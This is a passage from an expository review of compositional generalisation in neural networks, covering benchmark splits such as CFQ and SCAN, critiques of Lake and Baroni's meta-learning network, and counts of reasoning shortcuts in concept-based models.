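| Training pictures | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Test pictures | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The training pictures contain eight atoms: three reds, one blue, two circles and two squares. Their frequencies are 0.375, 0.125, 0.25 and 0.25. In the test, all four frequencies are 0.25. This gives

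D_A = 1 − (√(0.375 × 0.25) + √(0.125 × 0.25) + 0.25 + 0.25) = 0.017.

The only compound in both sets is the red square, which makes up a quarter of the training pictures and half of the test pictures, so

D_C = 1 − 0.25^0.1 × 0.5^0.9 = 0.533.

If a second blue square replaced the red square in training, the atoms would match exactly and the two sets would share no compounds. D_A would then be 0 and D_C would be 1. (The calculation for CFQ is more complicated, because it counts compounds of many sizes and gives less weight to those that nearly always occur inside the same larger one.)

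Keysers and colleagues allow an atom divergence of up to 0.02, which does not by itself ensure that every test atom occurs in training. Suppose one atom makes up 1% of the test and is missing from training, while the others keep their relative frequencies. The atom divergence is then 1 − √0.99, or about 0.005, which is well within the limit. Requiring every test atom to occur in training therefore has to be a separate condition, as it is in their paper.

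An algorithm that adds questions to the training or test set one at a time produced splits of CFQ with a compound divergence of about 0.7. Three architectures that scored 97% to 99% on a random split scored only 15% to 19% on these splits. At intermediate levels of divergence, accuracy fell as divergence rose. Compound divergence accounted for over 80% of the variation in accuracy between splits, while differences in length accounted for at most 22%. The most common error was leaving out part of the question. For example, the best system ignored "female" in "Which female Spanish film producer was M3's spouse?"

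These results are from 2019, for networks without pretraining. On SCAN, the same method produced splits on which the three architectures scored between 1% and 6%. In 2023, Sun and colleagues found that T5 scored between 11% and 34% on those splits.

CFQ is hard to assign to one of Hadley's levels. A compound can be new even though every word in it keeps a familiar position, so a split with high divergence may require only weak systematicity. Some questions contain nested clauses, and new combinations inside these would require quasi-systematicity.

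*Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler measure for images. Its index c is the minimum number of attributes that a test picture shares with the most similar training picture. Suppose the task is to name the size, shape and colour of an object. With c = 2, the test might include a small blue cube when training included small red cubes, large blue cubes and small blue balls. With c = 1, training might have included no small cubes of any colour. With c = 0, a test object may have no value in common with any training object, so the test no longer measures recombination.

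The researchers trained over 5,000 vision models on six sets of images, varying c while keeping the number of training images and combinations fixed. Almost every model scored perfectly when all the test combinations had occurred in training, and none did well when c was 0. In between, accuracy mostly rose with c. On two of the image sets, most models scored close to 100% when c was 2 or more but did poorly when it was 1.

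The difference affects what a pass can show about a network's structure. A network might have a single detector for "small cube", with no separate concepts of size and shape. It could still pass at c = 2 by combining this detector with one for blue to recognise a small blue cube. It would fail at c = 1, because it would never have seen a small cube. Camposampiero and colleagues point out that earlier studies used different values of c, which makes the results of those studies hard to compare.

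They also tested networks with a separate sub-network for each attribute. On one image set, these got 76.1% of the new combinations right, compared with 11.3% for an ordinary network. All of the vision models were trained with the correct label for every attribute, but most still could not recombine the attributes reliably. The driving system in the earlier example has a different problem, because it receives no such labels and may therefore learn the wrong concepts.

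### Passing in some other way

Vegner and colleagues credit Bastings and colleagues (2018) with the point that simple modelling tricks can produce good scores on SCAN. Lake and Baroni had already warned that a special copying mechanism, or special starting values for new words, might solve SCAN without helping on more general problems.

A copying mechanism might have a slot for the verb, into which it pastes the action the verb stands for. The engineers would have supplied that slot knowing what the test would be, so the score would be no evidence that the network had learned it or could do the same with other kinds of parts. This would be true even if, as one could argue, the slot is the sort of reusable structure Fodor and Pylyshyn had in mind.

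Pretraining also undermines SCAN's withheld-word split, which only works if the network has never encountered "jump" in a longer command. A system pretrained on a large amount of ordinary text has encountered "jump" many times in all sorts of sentences, so the word is new only relative to the benchmark's own training set.

Kim, Linzen and Smolensky (2022) tested whether earlier exposure to the words in COGS affects pretrained models' scores by replacing some of those words with meaningless strings of letters. Sun and colleagues extended the experiment to SCAN's "turn left" split and to GeoQuery, a set of geography questions written by people. The scores of pretrained models fell drastically, while those of models without pretraining did not. The combinations were as new as before, so the original scores probably overstated how well the pretrained models could combine unfamiliar words.

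The drop does not show how much of the original success came from prior exposure, because a language model may break a random string into several pieces, which could itself make the string harder to process. Prior exposure also does not guarantee success. BART and T5 were both trained on large amounts of text, but with "jump" withheld, BART scored 0.4% and T5 scored 95.0%.

Withheld combinations can also enter training through the questions that accompany pictures. CLEVR-CoGenT, a test with pictures of coloured blocks and questions about them, withholds some pairings of colour and shape from the training pictures. Berlot-Attwell, Carrell and colleagues noticed in *Attribute Diversity Determines the Systematicity Gap in VQA* that the training questions could still mention these pairings. In their version, CLEVR-HOPE, they removed each withheld pair from both the pictures and the questions.

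Their test also shows why a score needs a baseline. One part asks models trained without rubber cylinders simple questions such as "Are there any rubber cylinders?" A program that always answers "no" would get 75% right, so a score of 75% would not show that a model had learned to combine attributes. With enough training data, the models beat this baseline in over 93% of cases, counting each model on each withheld pair as one case, and in some cases they scored 100%. Most of the models had therefore learned something about combining attributes.

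### Failing for some other reason

Many researchers use these tests to check whether a model has learned a task as they intended. Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022), in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, observe that such studies treat a failure as proof that the model has not. Several results suggest that a failure does not prove this.

Sometimes the format of the answers lowers the scores. In COGS, the numbers in an answer refer to the positions of words in the sentence, so adding a word at the beginning would change every number but not the relations between the people and things. A network could work out who offered what to whom and still get the answer wrong because of one number. Wu, Manning and Potts (2023) addressed this with ReCOGS, which changes the format of the answers but keeps their meaning, and scores rose sharply. Vegner and colleagues cite the ReCOGS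 paper as an example of models failing partly because of how a dataset is built.

Sun and colleagues had a smaller version of the same problem. Some models put spaces in slightly different places from the official answer, or lacked a symbol that the answer required. Neither difference involves combining parts, so the researchers corrected for both before scoring.

Training details can matter as much as format. In *The Devil is in the Detail*, Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021) greatly improved transformers' scores on several of these benchmarks by changing details such as when training stopped and how the network encoded word positions. The improved and original versions usually scored similarly on a random split, which makes the right settings hard to find. Keysers and colleagues recommend choosing settings on a random split, because choosing them on the test combinations would leak information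 about the test. A researcher who follows this advice may end up with poor settings and blame the architecture for the low score. Choosing settings on the test combinations may produce a good score that applies only to one kind of new combination.

A network may also fail because it was trained on too few combinations, as with the image generators described earlier. Averaged over 29 withheld pairs, the main model tested by Berlot-Attwell and colleagues was 5 to 6 percentage points less accurate on new combinations than on familiar ones, and adding more training data did not reduce this gap. It varied with the number of pairings the two attributes allowed, from between 7 and 14 points for attributes with six possible pairings, such as material and shape, to usually close to zero for those with at least 16. The researchers acknowledge that the number of pairings may not explain this difference,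 because the attributes with the most pairings always included colour, which might simply be easier to combine.

Lippl and Stachenfeld (2025), in *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?*, give a mathematical account of how the training set can cause a failure. They study *kernel models*, which are simple enough to analyse exactly and which approximate some neural networks. Their models receive inputs that already represent the parts separately. They prove that, for an input with two parts z₁ and z₂, the output on a training case always has the form

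f(z₁, z₂) = f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂) + f₁₂(z₁, z₂).

The last term is a value for the pair as a whole, which lets the model memorise any training set. The model has no such value for a new pair, so only f₁ + f₂ remains.

Some tasks are impossible for a model of this kind. Suppose it must judge whether two items belong to the same group, where A and B are in one group and D and E are in another. If these pairs are all new, the model should give high scores to (A, B) and (D, E) and low scores to (A, E) and (D, B). But f(A, B) + f(D, E) always equals f(A, E) + f(D, B) on new pairs, because both sums contain the same four values. This is true even if the model has learned every training pair perfectly, and more examples of other pairs would not help.

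Lippl and Stachenfeld find two ways the model goes wrong even where it could succeed in principle. They call one *memorization leak*. Suppose the task is to add two hidden numbers between −4 and 4, and at least one number is zero in every training case. The training cases include 3 + 0 and 0 + 1 but never 3 + 1. Training tends to spread the right answer over all the available terms, so part of the 3 may go to f₁(3) and the rest to the memorised pair f₁₂(3, 0). On a new pair such as 3 + 1, the memorised part is missing and the answer is too small.

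The model's answers on new pairs are the true sums multiplied by

m = pS / (1 + (p − 2)S),

where p is how many different numbers appear in training with every possible partner (here only zero, so p = 1), and S is the strength with which the model represents each single part. If S is 0.4 for each part, leaving 0.2 for the pair as a whole, then m = 0.4/0.6, or two thirds. The model would answer 2.67 for 3 + 1. With p = 4, m rises to 0.89. Only when the model does not represent the pair at all (S = 0.5) does m reach 1.

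A test that counted only exact answers would score the model at zero, even though the model put all the sums in the right order and shrank them by the same factor. Lippl and Stachenfeld found the same shrinkage in deep networks that added the values of pictured digits or objects. As predicted, the shrinkage was generally less severe with larger training sets.

They call the other problem *shortcut bias*. It arises when the withheld combinations leave a misleading pattern in the remaining data. In their task, one part of the input determines which of two other parts matters. For example, a network might have to sort pictures into groups A and B. It should sort pictures on a light background by shape, with round in A and angular in B, and pictures on a dark background by colour, with warm in A and cool in B. The researchers withhold all pictures of angular shapes in warm colours.

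| Shape and colour | Light background | Dark background |
|---|---|---|
| Round, warm | A | A |
| Round, cool | A | B |
| Angular, cool | B | B |
| Angular, warm (withheld) | B | A |

The background alone would not help predict the answer if all four rows were included, but with the last row missing, two thirds of the light pictures belong in A and two thirds of the dark ones in B. A network can use the background to classify these and memorise the exceptions. However, the background predicts the wrong answer for every withheld picture.

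In Lippl and Stachenfeld's version of this task, deep networks did worse than chance when the whole row was missing from training. They did better than chance when only some of its combinations were missing, because the background then predicted the answer less well. So the split had made the background a proxy for the answer, one that would not have worked on the full set of pictures. The failure shows that these networks relied on the proxy, but not that they would have with a different training set.

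### One ability or several

If these tests all measure the same ability, a system that does better than another on one of them should usually do better on the rest. Sun and colleagues checked this with six systems and 18 splits of four datasets: SCAN, COGS, GeoQuery and Spider, a set of database questions written by people. For each pair of splits, they compared the order in which the systems finished, using a measure called Kendall's τ:

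τ = (pairs of systems in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs.

Six systems form 15 pairs. If two splits rank 13 of those pairs the same way and 2 the opposite way, τ is 11/15, or 0.73. Sun and colleagues counted anything above 0.7 as high agreement, and only 10 of the 153 pairs of splits reached that level. The average τ was 0.22, which corresponds to about nine pairs of systems ranked the same way and six ranked the opposite way, not far from what random orderings would give.

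Some of the disagreement is noise. When the researchers retrained the same systems from new random starting points and compared the results on the same split, the average τ was only 0.76. On some splits, chance also largely determines the order. With "jump" withheld, for example, five of the six systems scored 0.4% or less. Sun and colleagues found almost no link between how hard the splits were and how well they agreed. Six systems are few, but the average of 0.22 is so far below 0.76 that noise is unlikely to explain all of the disagreement.

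Splits built on the same principle agreed only slightly more than average. The average τ was 0.32 for pairs of splits that used the same method on different data, and 0.38 for pairs that used different methods on the same data. For the splits that tested longer inputs or answers, agreement between datasets ranged from −0.09 to 0.54. A system's ability to handle greater length on SCAN therefore barely predicted its ability to do so on COGS.

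System rankings were more similar across datasets written by people than across artificial ones, with an average τ of 0.54 compared with 0.22. However, several of the highest values came from comparing a random split with a combination split. For example, the ranking on ordinary GeoQuery questions closely matched the ranking on new combinations in Spider (τ = 0.84). In such cases, the combination test may mostly reflect how well the systems turn questions into queries.

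These results do not rule out a general ability to recombine parts. Each test might measure that ability along with others, such as producing long answers, handling an odd format or knowing the vocabulary, and those other abilities might determine how the systems rank. But a high score on one split is weak evidence of success on another, and anyone claiming that one system is more systematic than another has to specify the data and the split.

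## A network said to meet the challenge

Five years after introducing SCAN, Lake and Baroni (2023) presented a network that performed about as well as people on a similar test. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, they wrote that they "successfully address" the challenge Fodor and Pylyshyn posed in 1988. Two groups of critics have since tested Lake and Baroni's networks on other items and found many that the networks fail.

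### Learning a language from fourteen examples

The test uses a small language of nonsense words, each phrase of which stands for a row of coloured discs.

| Word | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| dax, wif, lug, zup | One colour each | "dax" is RED |
| fep | Repeat the colour before it three times | "dax fep" is RED RED RED |
| blicket | Put the first colour on both sides of the second | "wif blicket dax" is GREEN RED GREEN |
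| kiki | Swap what comes before it with what comes after | "dax kiki lug" is BLUE RED |

A learner sees 14 phrases with their answers and must then answer ten new ones. The word "zup" appears only on its own in the examples, as "jump" did in SCAN, but all ten queries combine it with other words. One of the hardest is "zup blicket wif kiki dax fep". If "zup" is yellow, the part before "kiki" gives YELLOW GREEN YELLOW and the part after gives RED RED RED. "Kiki" swaps the two parts, so the answer is RED RED RED YELLOW GREEN YELLOW.

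A transformer trained on the 14 examples alone got none of the queries right in any of ten runs. Lake and Baroni therefore gave a network of the same type practice in learning languages, a method they call *meta-learning for compositionality*. They trained it on 100,000 episodes, each with its own randomly generated language. The words stayed the same but their meanings changed, so "dax" might be a colour in one episode and an operation in the next. In each episode the network received the examples and a query as a single input and had to write the answer. Memorising one meaning of "dax" would not help, so the network had to work out the meaning from the examples each time. The researchers then froze the network's weights and gave it the test language, which they had kept out of training.

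Whether this counts as a held-out combination test depends on whether one considers only the test episode or all of training. The combination "zup fep" is new within the episode, but during training the network had seen "zup" next to operation words in a great many other languages. As Goodale and Mascarenhas point out, every part of the test language lay within the range of the training languages, and only the language as a whole was new.

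Lake and Baroni trained a network on SCAN while shuffling the meanings of words such as "jump" and "walk" between episodes. The network got 0.22% of the withheld "jump" commands wrong, compared with 99.27% for the same architecture with ordinary training. But the shuffling often puts the word "jump" where "walk" used to be, and the action JUMP in the middle of long answers. Networks trained on the original split never had that practice. Lake and Baroni's network got every item wrong on SCAN's length split, which the shuffling does not help with.

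### The comparison with people

Twenty-five people learned the language of discs in stages, with the examples left on the screen so that they did not have to memorise them. They answered 80.7% of the queries correctly. In about a quarter of their errors, they gave exactly one disc per word, as if "fep" named a colour too.

Lake and Baroni wanted a model that reproduced people's errors as well as their correct answers. In training, they paired 80% of the queries with the correct answer and 20% with a kind of error that people make. The best of ten runs got all ten test queries right when it gave its single most likely answer, and Lake and Baroni report an average of 92.9% over the ten runs. To compare the best run with people, they sampled its answers in proportion to the probability it assigned them.

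| | People | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 80.7% | 82.4% |
| Correct when the answer was longer than any in the examples | 72.5% | 77.8% |
| Share of errors with one disc per word | 24.4% | 56.3% |

The researchers chose the 80% in training to match people's accuracy, so the close match in the first row is less impressive than it looks. The network also predicted fairly well which queries people would find hard (a correlation of 0.79, over only ten queries). But a symbolic program with the correct rules built in, which made the same kinds of errors, predicted people's answers just as well. Its log-likelihood was −357.2, against −358.1 for the network (higher is better).

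The network did have an advantage on a second task, in which people guessed what seven phrases might mean without seeing any examples. After training on some people's guesses, it predicted other people's guesses much better than a symbolic program did (−693.1 against −1,008.5).

### New queries in the same language

Goodale and Mascarenhas kept the test language and its 14 examples but changed the query. They used a version of the network that Lake and Baroni had trained only on correct answers, so imitation of human errors cannot explain its mistakes. They generated 100 random queries with Lake and Baroni's code and tested each one under every pairing of words and colours. The network solved 51 queries under every pairing, 24 under only some and 25 under none.

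The original ten queries were evidently easier for the network than most. Five of them contain only one operation word. If the ten had been drawn at random from a pool like this one, the chance that all of them would come from the fully solved half would be 0.51¹⁰, or about 1 in 800. Even ten successes on randomly drawn queries would not have established much, since a network that fails on 26% of queries still passes ten in a row about 5% of the time.

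Much can depend on the choice of a single test item. The original test included "zup blicket zup kiki zup fep", which the network solved. The answer is six yellow discs, three from "zup blicket zup" and three from "zup fep". Someone who wrongly grouped the words as "zup blicket (zup kiki zup fep)" would get four yellow discs with another on each side, which also makes six, so a correct answer to this query does not rule out the wrong grouping.

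The two groupings give different answers when the first word is changed to "dax". The right answer to "dax blicket zup kiki zup fep" is YELLOW YELLOW YELLOW RED YELLOW RED, while the wrong grouping gives RED YELLOW YELLOW YELLOW YELLOW RED. Goodale and Mascarenhas found that the network gave the right answer for 1,993 of 4,320 pairings of words and colours (46%), and the wrong grouping's answer for 1,045. Most of the remaining answers fit neither grouping.

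The examples rule out the wrong grouping. One of them, "wif blicket dax kiki lug", is BLUE GREEN RED GREEN, but it would be GREEN BLUE RED GREEN if "kiki" applied first. Other queries in the original test do distinguish the groupings, including "zup blicket wif kiki dax fep", and the network passed those. So the network could group the words correctly in one phrase but often failed to in another with the same structure.

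Accuracy on the "dax blicket zup kiki zup fep" pattern also depended on which colour appeared only on its own in the examples. Brenden Lake suggested to the critics that the particular order of the examples might be lowering the network's accuracy, so they repeated the test with the order shuffled. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Order of examples | Blue | Green | Pink | Purple | Red | Yellow |
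|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 56 | 62 | 38 | 50 | 54 | 16 |
| Shuffled | 60 | 73 | 67 | 69 | 76 | 41 |

Shuffling raised the average to 64%, so Lake was partly right. But nothing in the language makes yellow different from red, so a learner that had worked out the rules would do equally well with either. The effect of the order also counts against the network. In 2023, Lake and Baroni had called GPT-4 "fragile" on their task, partly because its score fell from 58% to 14% when they put the examples and queries in random order instead of listing those with the shortest answers first.

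### Repeating once, four times or nine times

Every operation in the training languages produced between two and eight discs. Goodale and Mascarenhas changed "fep" from "repeat three times" to "repeat n times" and tried different values of n. Between two and eight, accuracy fell as n rose, in line with how often such rules appeared in training. The network could not learn to repeat a colour nine times, or once, which means leaving it unchanged. For these two values of n, it failed even when the query was identical to one of the examples and it only had to copy the answer.

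The failure at nine could be a problem with long answers, which the network also had on SCAN, but that cannot explain the failure at one. The critics also trained a new network without any rules of length four. It could not reliably repeat a colour four times, although it had practised shorter and longer repetitions, so a problem with long answers cannot explain that failure either. When they trained a network with all lengths from two to eight equally common, it did badly throughout. This result is harder to interpret, because Lake and Baroni say that some of their own runs also failed to train properly.

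These failures involved new lengths, whereas an earlier test involved only new orders. Lake and Baroni had tested their networks on 26 operations that never occurred in training, and the three best networks scored over 99%. All 26 operations placed eight discs in some new order, and eight was a length the networks had practised. Both new orders and new lengths are "novel rules", but success with new orders did not predict success with new lengths.

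Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, questioned how new the other test languages were. Besides the language given to people, Lake and Baroni had set aside 200 languages to check the network during training, and it scored about 95% on them. In 179 of the 200, the set of operations had already occurred in training with different names and colours. The network could have done well on these by recalling a familiar set of operations and matching the new words to it. This objection does not apply to the language given to people, because Lake and Baroni had excluded its set of operations from training, whatever names were used.

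Woydt and colleagues measured success rates of 41%, 52% and 54% on the three languages where the network did worst. They seem to have used the version trained to imitate human errors, which should make some mistakes, though not this many. In the worst case, the network treated a word meaning "twice" as if it meant "three times". The examples used that word only once, in a phrase that also contained the word for "three times". Since the critics picked the worst languages, these figures show that the network has gaps but not how common they are. The 100 random queries are better evidence on that.

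### Human limits, competence and imitation

One defence of the network is that nobody gave the new queries to people. People missed about a fifth of the original queries, and they might also have trouble grouping the words in longer ones. Goodale and Mascarenhas strongly suspect that people would do better than the network, but they have no data and argue that the method's supporters should collect it. That seems fair, since the claim of human-like performance on this task rests on ten queries. Two possibilities are also hard to believe and would be easy to test: that people would do much worse when the withheld colour is yellow, and that they could learn to repeat a disc three times and five times but not four.

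Another defence relies on the difference between competence and performance. The network may have the ability but be prevented from using it, as a distracted person might be. But the network has all the examples in front of it, and a memory limit would not stop it from repeating a disc once. Without an account of what interferes, this defence could excuse any failure.

Evidence from inside a network could supply such an account. *An explainable transformer circuit for compositional generalization* (Tang, Lake and Jazayeri, 2025) traces how a smaller transformer solves a similar task, on which it got 98% of new episodes right. Suppose A is red, B is blue and D is pink, and an example shows that "A S D" gives pink, red. The query is "B S A". The first disc in the example is pink, the colour of D, which is the third symbol. The network therefore looks up the third symbol in the query, A, and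 writes red. It then does the same for the second disc and writes blue. When the researchers swapped the stored positions of A and B, the part of the network that selects the next colour shifted its attention from red to blue, as this account predicts.

This is fairly good evidence of representational systematicity, because the network uses the same positions whatever symbols fill them. It partly answers the complaint, also made by Goodale and Mascarenhas, that the 2023 paper dealt only with behaviour. But Tang and colleagues studied a different network from the one in that paper, and they leave open whether larger networks contain similar mechanisms. They also do not show that training has to produce such a mechanism.

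Woydt and colleagues think a training method would answer Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge if it *reliably* produced systematic networks. One such network would not be enough, since it might only implement a symbol system. By that standard, the differences between runs count against the 2023 method. Accuracy on the ten queries had a standard deviation of 8.2 percentage points across the ten runs, and the 100% came from the best run.

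A defender could also say that the aim was to match human behaviour, errors included. The comparison with people supports this more modest claim, at least for the tasks in the experiment. However, the paper claims to meet the 1988 challenge, and Goodale and Mascarenhas object that imitation cannot meet it. Baroni also described the result more broadly, writing in ICREA's *Can neural networks learn fast, like children do?* that the method lets language systems learn "compositionally", as children do.

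The two sides disagree less about the method's limits than their papers' titles suggest. Lake and Baroni acknowledged in 2023 that their network does not automatically handle kinds of generalisation it has not practised. Irie and Lake (2024), in *Overcoming classic challenges for artificial neural networks by providing incentives and practice*, present this as a general feature of meta-learning, which works when a new problem resembles the practice problems and will probably fail when it is very different. This explains the failures to repeat a disc once or nine times, but it less easily explains the 49 random queries that the network failed under at least some pairings, since these used the same language, examples and operations as the ten it had passed.

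## Why outcome training leaves the concept open

Lake and Baroni's network received words such as "dax" as ready-made units. The driving system from the earlier example has to form its concepts from images, and its designers correct only its decisions. Researchers have worked out mathematically when this kind of training determines what the concepts mean. Most of their results are for systems that, like this one, have a separate concept extractor and task rule.

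### From image to outcome

Each input x, such as a dashcam image, has true concept values g. In the driving example, g has two entries, for pedestrian and red light, so g = (1, 0) means there is a pedestrian and no red light. The concept extractor f turns the input into concept values c = f(x), and the task rule β turns these into an outcome β(c). The correct outcome is β(g).

Marconato and colleagues assume that the image always determines the true concept values, that the concepts contain everything that matters for the outcome, and that the designers have written the correct rule, which gives exactly one outcome for each combination of values. Any problem that remains under these generous assumptions cannot be due to blurry images or a badly written rule.

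A concept remapping α describes what the extractor does without mentioning images. If the extractor gives the values c for every image whose true values are g, then α(g) = c. The intended remapping is the identity, α(g) = g. A system is right on all its training cases if

β(α(g)) = β(g) for every combination g that occurs in training.

A reasoning shortcut is any remapping other than the identity that meets this condition.

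### Why more data does not help

These systems usually learn by maximising the log-likelihood, which is the average logarithm of the probability they assign to the correct outcome. This average is at most 0, and reaches 0 only when the system is certain of the right outcome on every input. The concepts affect the score only through the task rule, so a system is optimal exactly when the rule, applied to the extractor's output, gives the right outcome on every input that can occur.

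Suppose the rule maps two combinations, p and p′, to the same outcome, and p occurs in training. An extractor that outputs p′ whenever the true combination is p, but is otherwise perfect, leads to the same outcomes as a perfect extractor. The system that uses it is therefore also optimal, even though some of its concepts are wrong. Unlimited data would not reveal the error, because the two systems give the same outcome on every input. The argument only requires that the extractor be flexible enough to make this substitution.

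When there are more combinations of concepts than outcomes, as there usually are, some combinations must share an outcome. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) uses a more realistic driving task with 21 yes-or-no concepts and four yes-or-no actions, which gives up to about two million combinations of concepts and at most 16 outcomes.

The concepts can also be badly wrong. Yang and colleagues (2024), whose analysis Marconato and colleagues summarise, measured concept error by how little probability the extractor gives to the true values. They proved that if some training outcome is consistent with more than one combination of concept values, this error can grow without limit as the extractor becomes confident in the wrong values, while the outcome error stays at zero.

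### Counting the shortcuts

The number of reasoning shortcuts in a task is

N = Σ_{α ∈ A} 1[β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in S] − 1.

A is the set of remappings the extractor can produce, and S is the set of combinations that occur in training. The bracket is 1 for each remapping that fits and 0 otherwise, and the final −1 removes the identity. The formula covers only definite remappings, in which the extractor always gives the same values for the same true combination.

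If the extractor can produce any remapping and training includes every combination, each combination can be remapped to any combination with the same outcome. M combinations that share an outcome can therefore be remapped in M^M ways, and multiplying these numbers across outcomes gives the number of remappings that fit the training data. In the driving task, one combination leads to "go" and three lead to "stop", so 1 × 3³ = 27 remappings fit, and 26 of them are shortcuts.

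Another small case is XOR ("exclusive or"), whose outcome is 1 if exactly one of two bits is 1, and 0 otherwise. There are 4⁴ = 256 remappings of the four inputs. Each outcome has two inputs, so 2² × 2² = 16 remappings give the correct outcome for all four inputs, and 15 of these are unintended. The table shows two of the unintended remappings beside the intended one.

| True bits | XOR | Intended | Both bits flipped | Answer in the second bit |
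|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

In the last column, the extractor computes the XOR itself and stores the result in the second bit, so the rule has nothing left to compute.

The count falls sharply if the same network reads each bit separately, without access to the other. That network can read every bit correctly, flip every bit, always output 0 or always output 1. Always giving the same output makes the XOR 0 on every input, which is wrong for half of them. Reading correctly and flipping both give the right XOR on every input, so flipping is the only shortcut left.

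Marconato and colleagues (2023) tested a version with three bits, where the outcome is 1 if the number of 1s is odd. Each outcome has four combinations, so 4⁴ × 4⁴ = 65,536 remappings preserve every outcome. They trained three types of system on all eight inputs until 30 of each type predicted the outcomes almost perfectly. The systems received the true bits as input, so the extractor only had to copy them, yet all 90 systems learned a shortcut. When they made the extractor handle each bit separately, none learned one. The formula predicts this if the same network reads all three bits, because flipping all three bits always changes the outcome.

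However, the number of fitting remappings does not determine how likely a network is to learn the intended concepts. Marconato and colleagues write that there is no reason for training to favour one fitting remapping over another. The score does not favour any of them, but the network's design and starting values could still favour the intended concepts or a particular shortcut.

### What changes the count

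The count depends on the task rule, the combinations in training, the training objective and the limits on the extractor. The table shows the effect of changing only the rule. It compares four rules on two bits, a and b, with all four inputs in training.

| Rule | Combinations per outcome | Shortcuts, any extractor | Shortcuts, one reader for both bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2a + b | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |
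| a + b | 1, 2, 1 | 3 | 0 |
| a XOR b | 2, 2 | 15 | 1 |
| a OR b (the driving rule) | 1, 3 | 26 | 0 |

The rule 2a + b has no shortcuts because every combination has its own outcome. The last column is also encouraging for the driving rule, but only if each bit comes in its own picture. A dashcam image shows pedestrians and traffic lights together, so the part of a network meant to detect pedestrians can respond to red lights too.

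Marconato and colleagues use handwritten digits to show how rules and training combinations interact. One network reads each digit separately and is trained on two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. It could read 2 as 4, 3 as 1, 4 as 3 and 5 as 6, and both sums would still be right. Ten pairs of readings for 4 and 5 add up to 9, and six pairs for 3 and 2 add up to 5. The table gives the number of shortcuts for this training set and some extensions of it.

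| Training signal | Readings that fit | Shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| The two sums | 60 | 59 |
| The sums, and whether the first digit is greater | 15 | 14 |
| The sums and the products | 4 | 3 |
| The sums, the products and the comparison | 1 | 0 |
| The two sums, plus 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 | 1 | 0 |

Training on several tasks at once allows fewer readings, because the same readings have to satisfy every task. For these two pairs, a network that reads 4 as 5 and 5 as 4 still gets both the sums and the products right, so Marconato and colleagues are not quite right to state that the two tasks together leave only the intended reading. Adding the comparison rules out this swap.

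The last row keeps the same rule and adds new combinations of digits that had all appeared in the original sums. To satisfy 5 + 5 = 10, the network must read 5 correctly. That determines how it must read 4 and 3, and the reading of 3 then determines the reading of 2.

Training on more combinations does not always help this much. The driving task has 26 shortcuts even when training includes every combination. If no training image contains both a pedestrian and a red light, the number rises to 35, because the extractor may then assign any of the four combinations to that case. Some of these remappings are wrong only on the missing combination, so the formula also counts a failure to recombine familiar concepts as a shortcut.

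Designers can also change the training objective. Marconato and colleagues (2023) analyse one option, which is to penalise the system unless a second network can reconstruct the image from the concepts and a separate record of style, such as handwriting. This rules out remappings that give two different combinations the same values. It leaves 5 of the 26 shortcuts in the driving task and 3 of the 15 in XOR. The driving system that swaps pedestrians and red lights remains possible because it still gives every combination different values.

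This result holds only if the style record contains no information about the concepts. Otherwise, the system could use it to store whatever its concepts leave out. Complex images are also difficult to reconstruct accurately. Another penalty encourages the system to use all its concept values about equally often, but Marconato and colleagues note that nobody has proved that this reduces the count. Training on labels for the concepts themselves changes the objective more directly, but these labels are expensive.

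Counting by hand soon becomes impossible. Two yes-or-no concepts have 256 remappings, three have about 17 million, and four have 1.8 × 10¹⁹. A program called countrss therefore translates the task into a logical formula whose solutions correspond one-to-one to the remappings that fit, and uses a solver to estimate their number. Designers can run it before training anything, since it needs only the rule, the training combinations and any other constraints.

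The program assumes that the extractor handles concepts separately, because the formula would otherwise be too large for current solvers. If the real extractor can mix concepts, the true count may be much higher than the estimate. Marconato and colleagues also describe a procedure by Takemura and colleagues (2026) that checks whether the training constraints leave only the intended remapping, but doesn't estimate how many others there are.

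### When outcomes are enough

A count of zero does not by itself guarantee the intended concepts, because an extractor usually gives probabilities, which can be split between concepts, and the formula does not count such mixtures. For example, when there is a pedestrian, the extractor might put half its probability on "pedestrian only" and half on "red light only". The driving rule gives "stop" in both cases, so the system still gives the right decision a probability of 1.

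Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, proved that a count of zero also excludes the mixtures, provided that hedging between different outcomes always makes a system less certain. For example, if an extractor splits its probability evenly between the digit pairs (0, 1) and (0, 2), a rule that adds them using probabilities gives the sums 1 and 2 a probability of one half each. An optimal system of this kind can hedge only between combinations that share the right outcome, so its remapping is a mixture of definite remappings that all fit the training data. If only the identity fits, no mixture is possible, and every optimal system has the intended concepts. Theorists call this property *identifiability*.

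This guarantee covers systems that fit perfectly, with no limit on data. Wang and colleagues (2023) obtained one for finite training sets, which Marconato and colleagues present. They consider systems that use the same reader for each of k parts, such as the digits in a sum. A rule is *k-unambiguous* if

β(c, …, c) ≠ β(c′, …, c′) whenever c ≠ c′.

k copies of one value must never give the same outcome as k copies of another. Adding two bits meets this condition, since 0 + 0 = 0 and 1 + 1 = 2, but XOR does not, because two 0s and two 1s both give 0.

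Repeated values matter because they expose consistent misreadings. A reader that sometimes takes a 3 for a 4 will occasionally do so twice on the pair (3, 3) and answer 8 instead of 6. If it misreads a small share e of the 3s, both readings go wrong in about e² of these pairs, or e^k with k parts. A low outcome error therefore limits the concept error. When the outcome error is small,

concept error ≤ constant × (outcome error)^(1/k).

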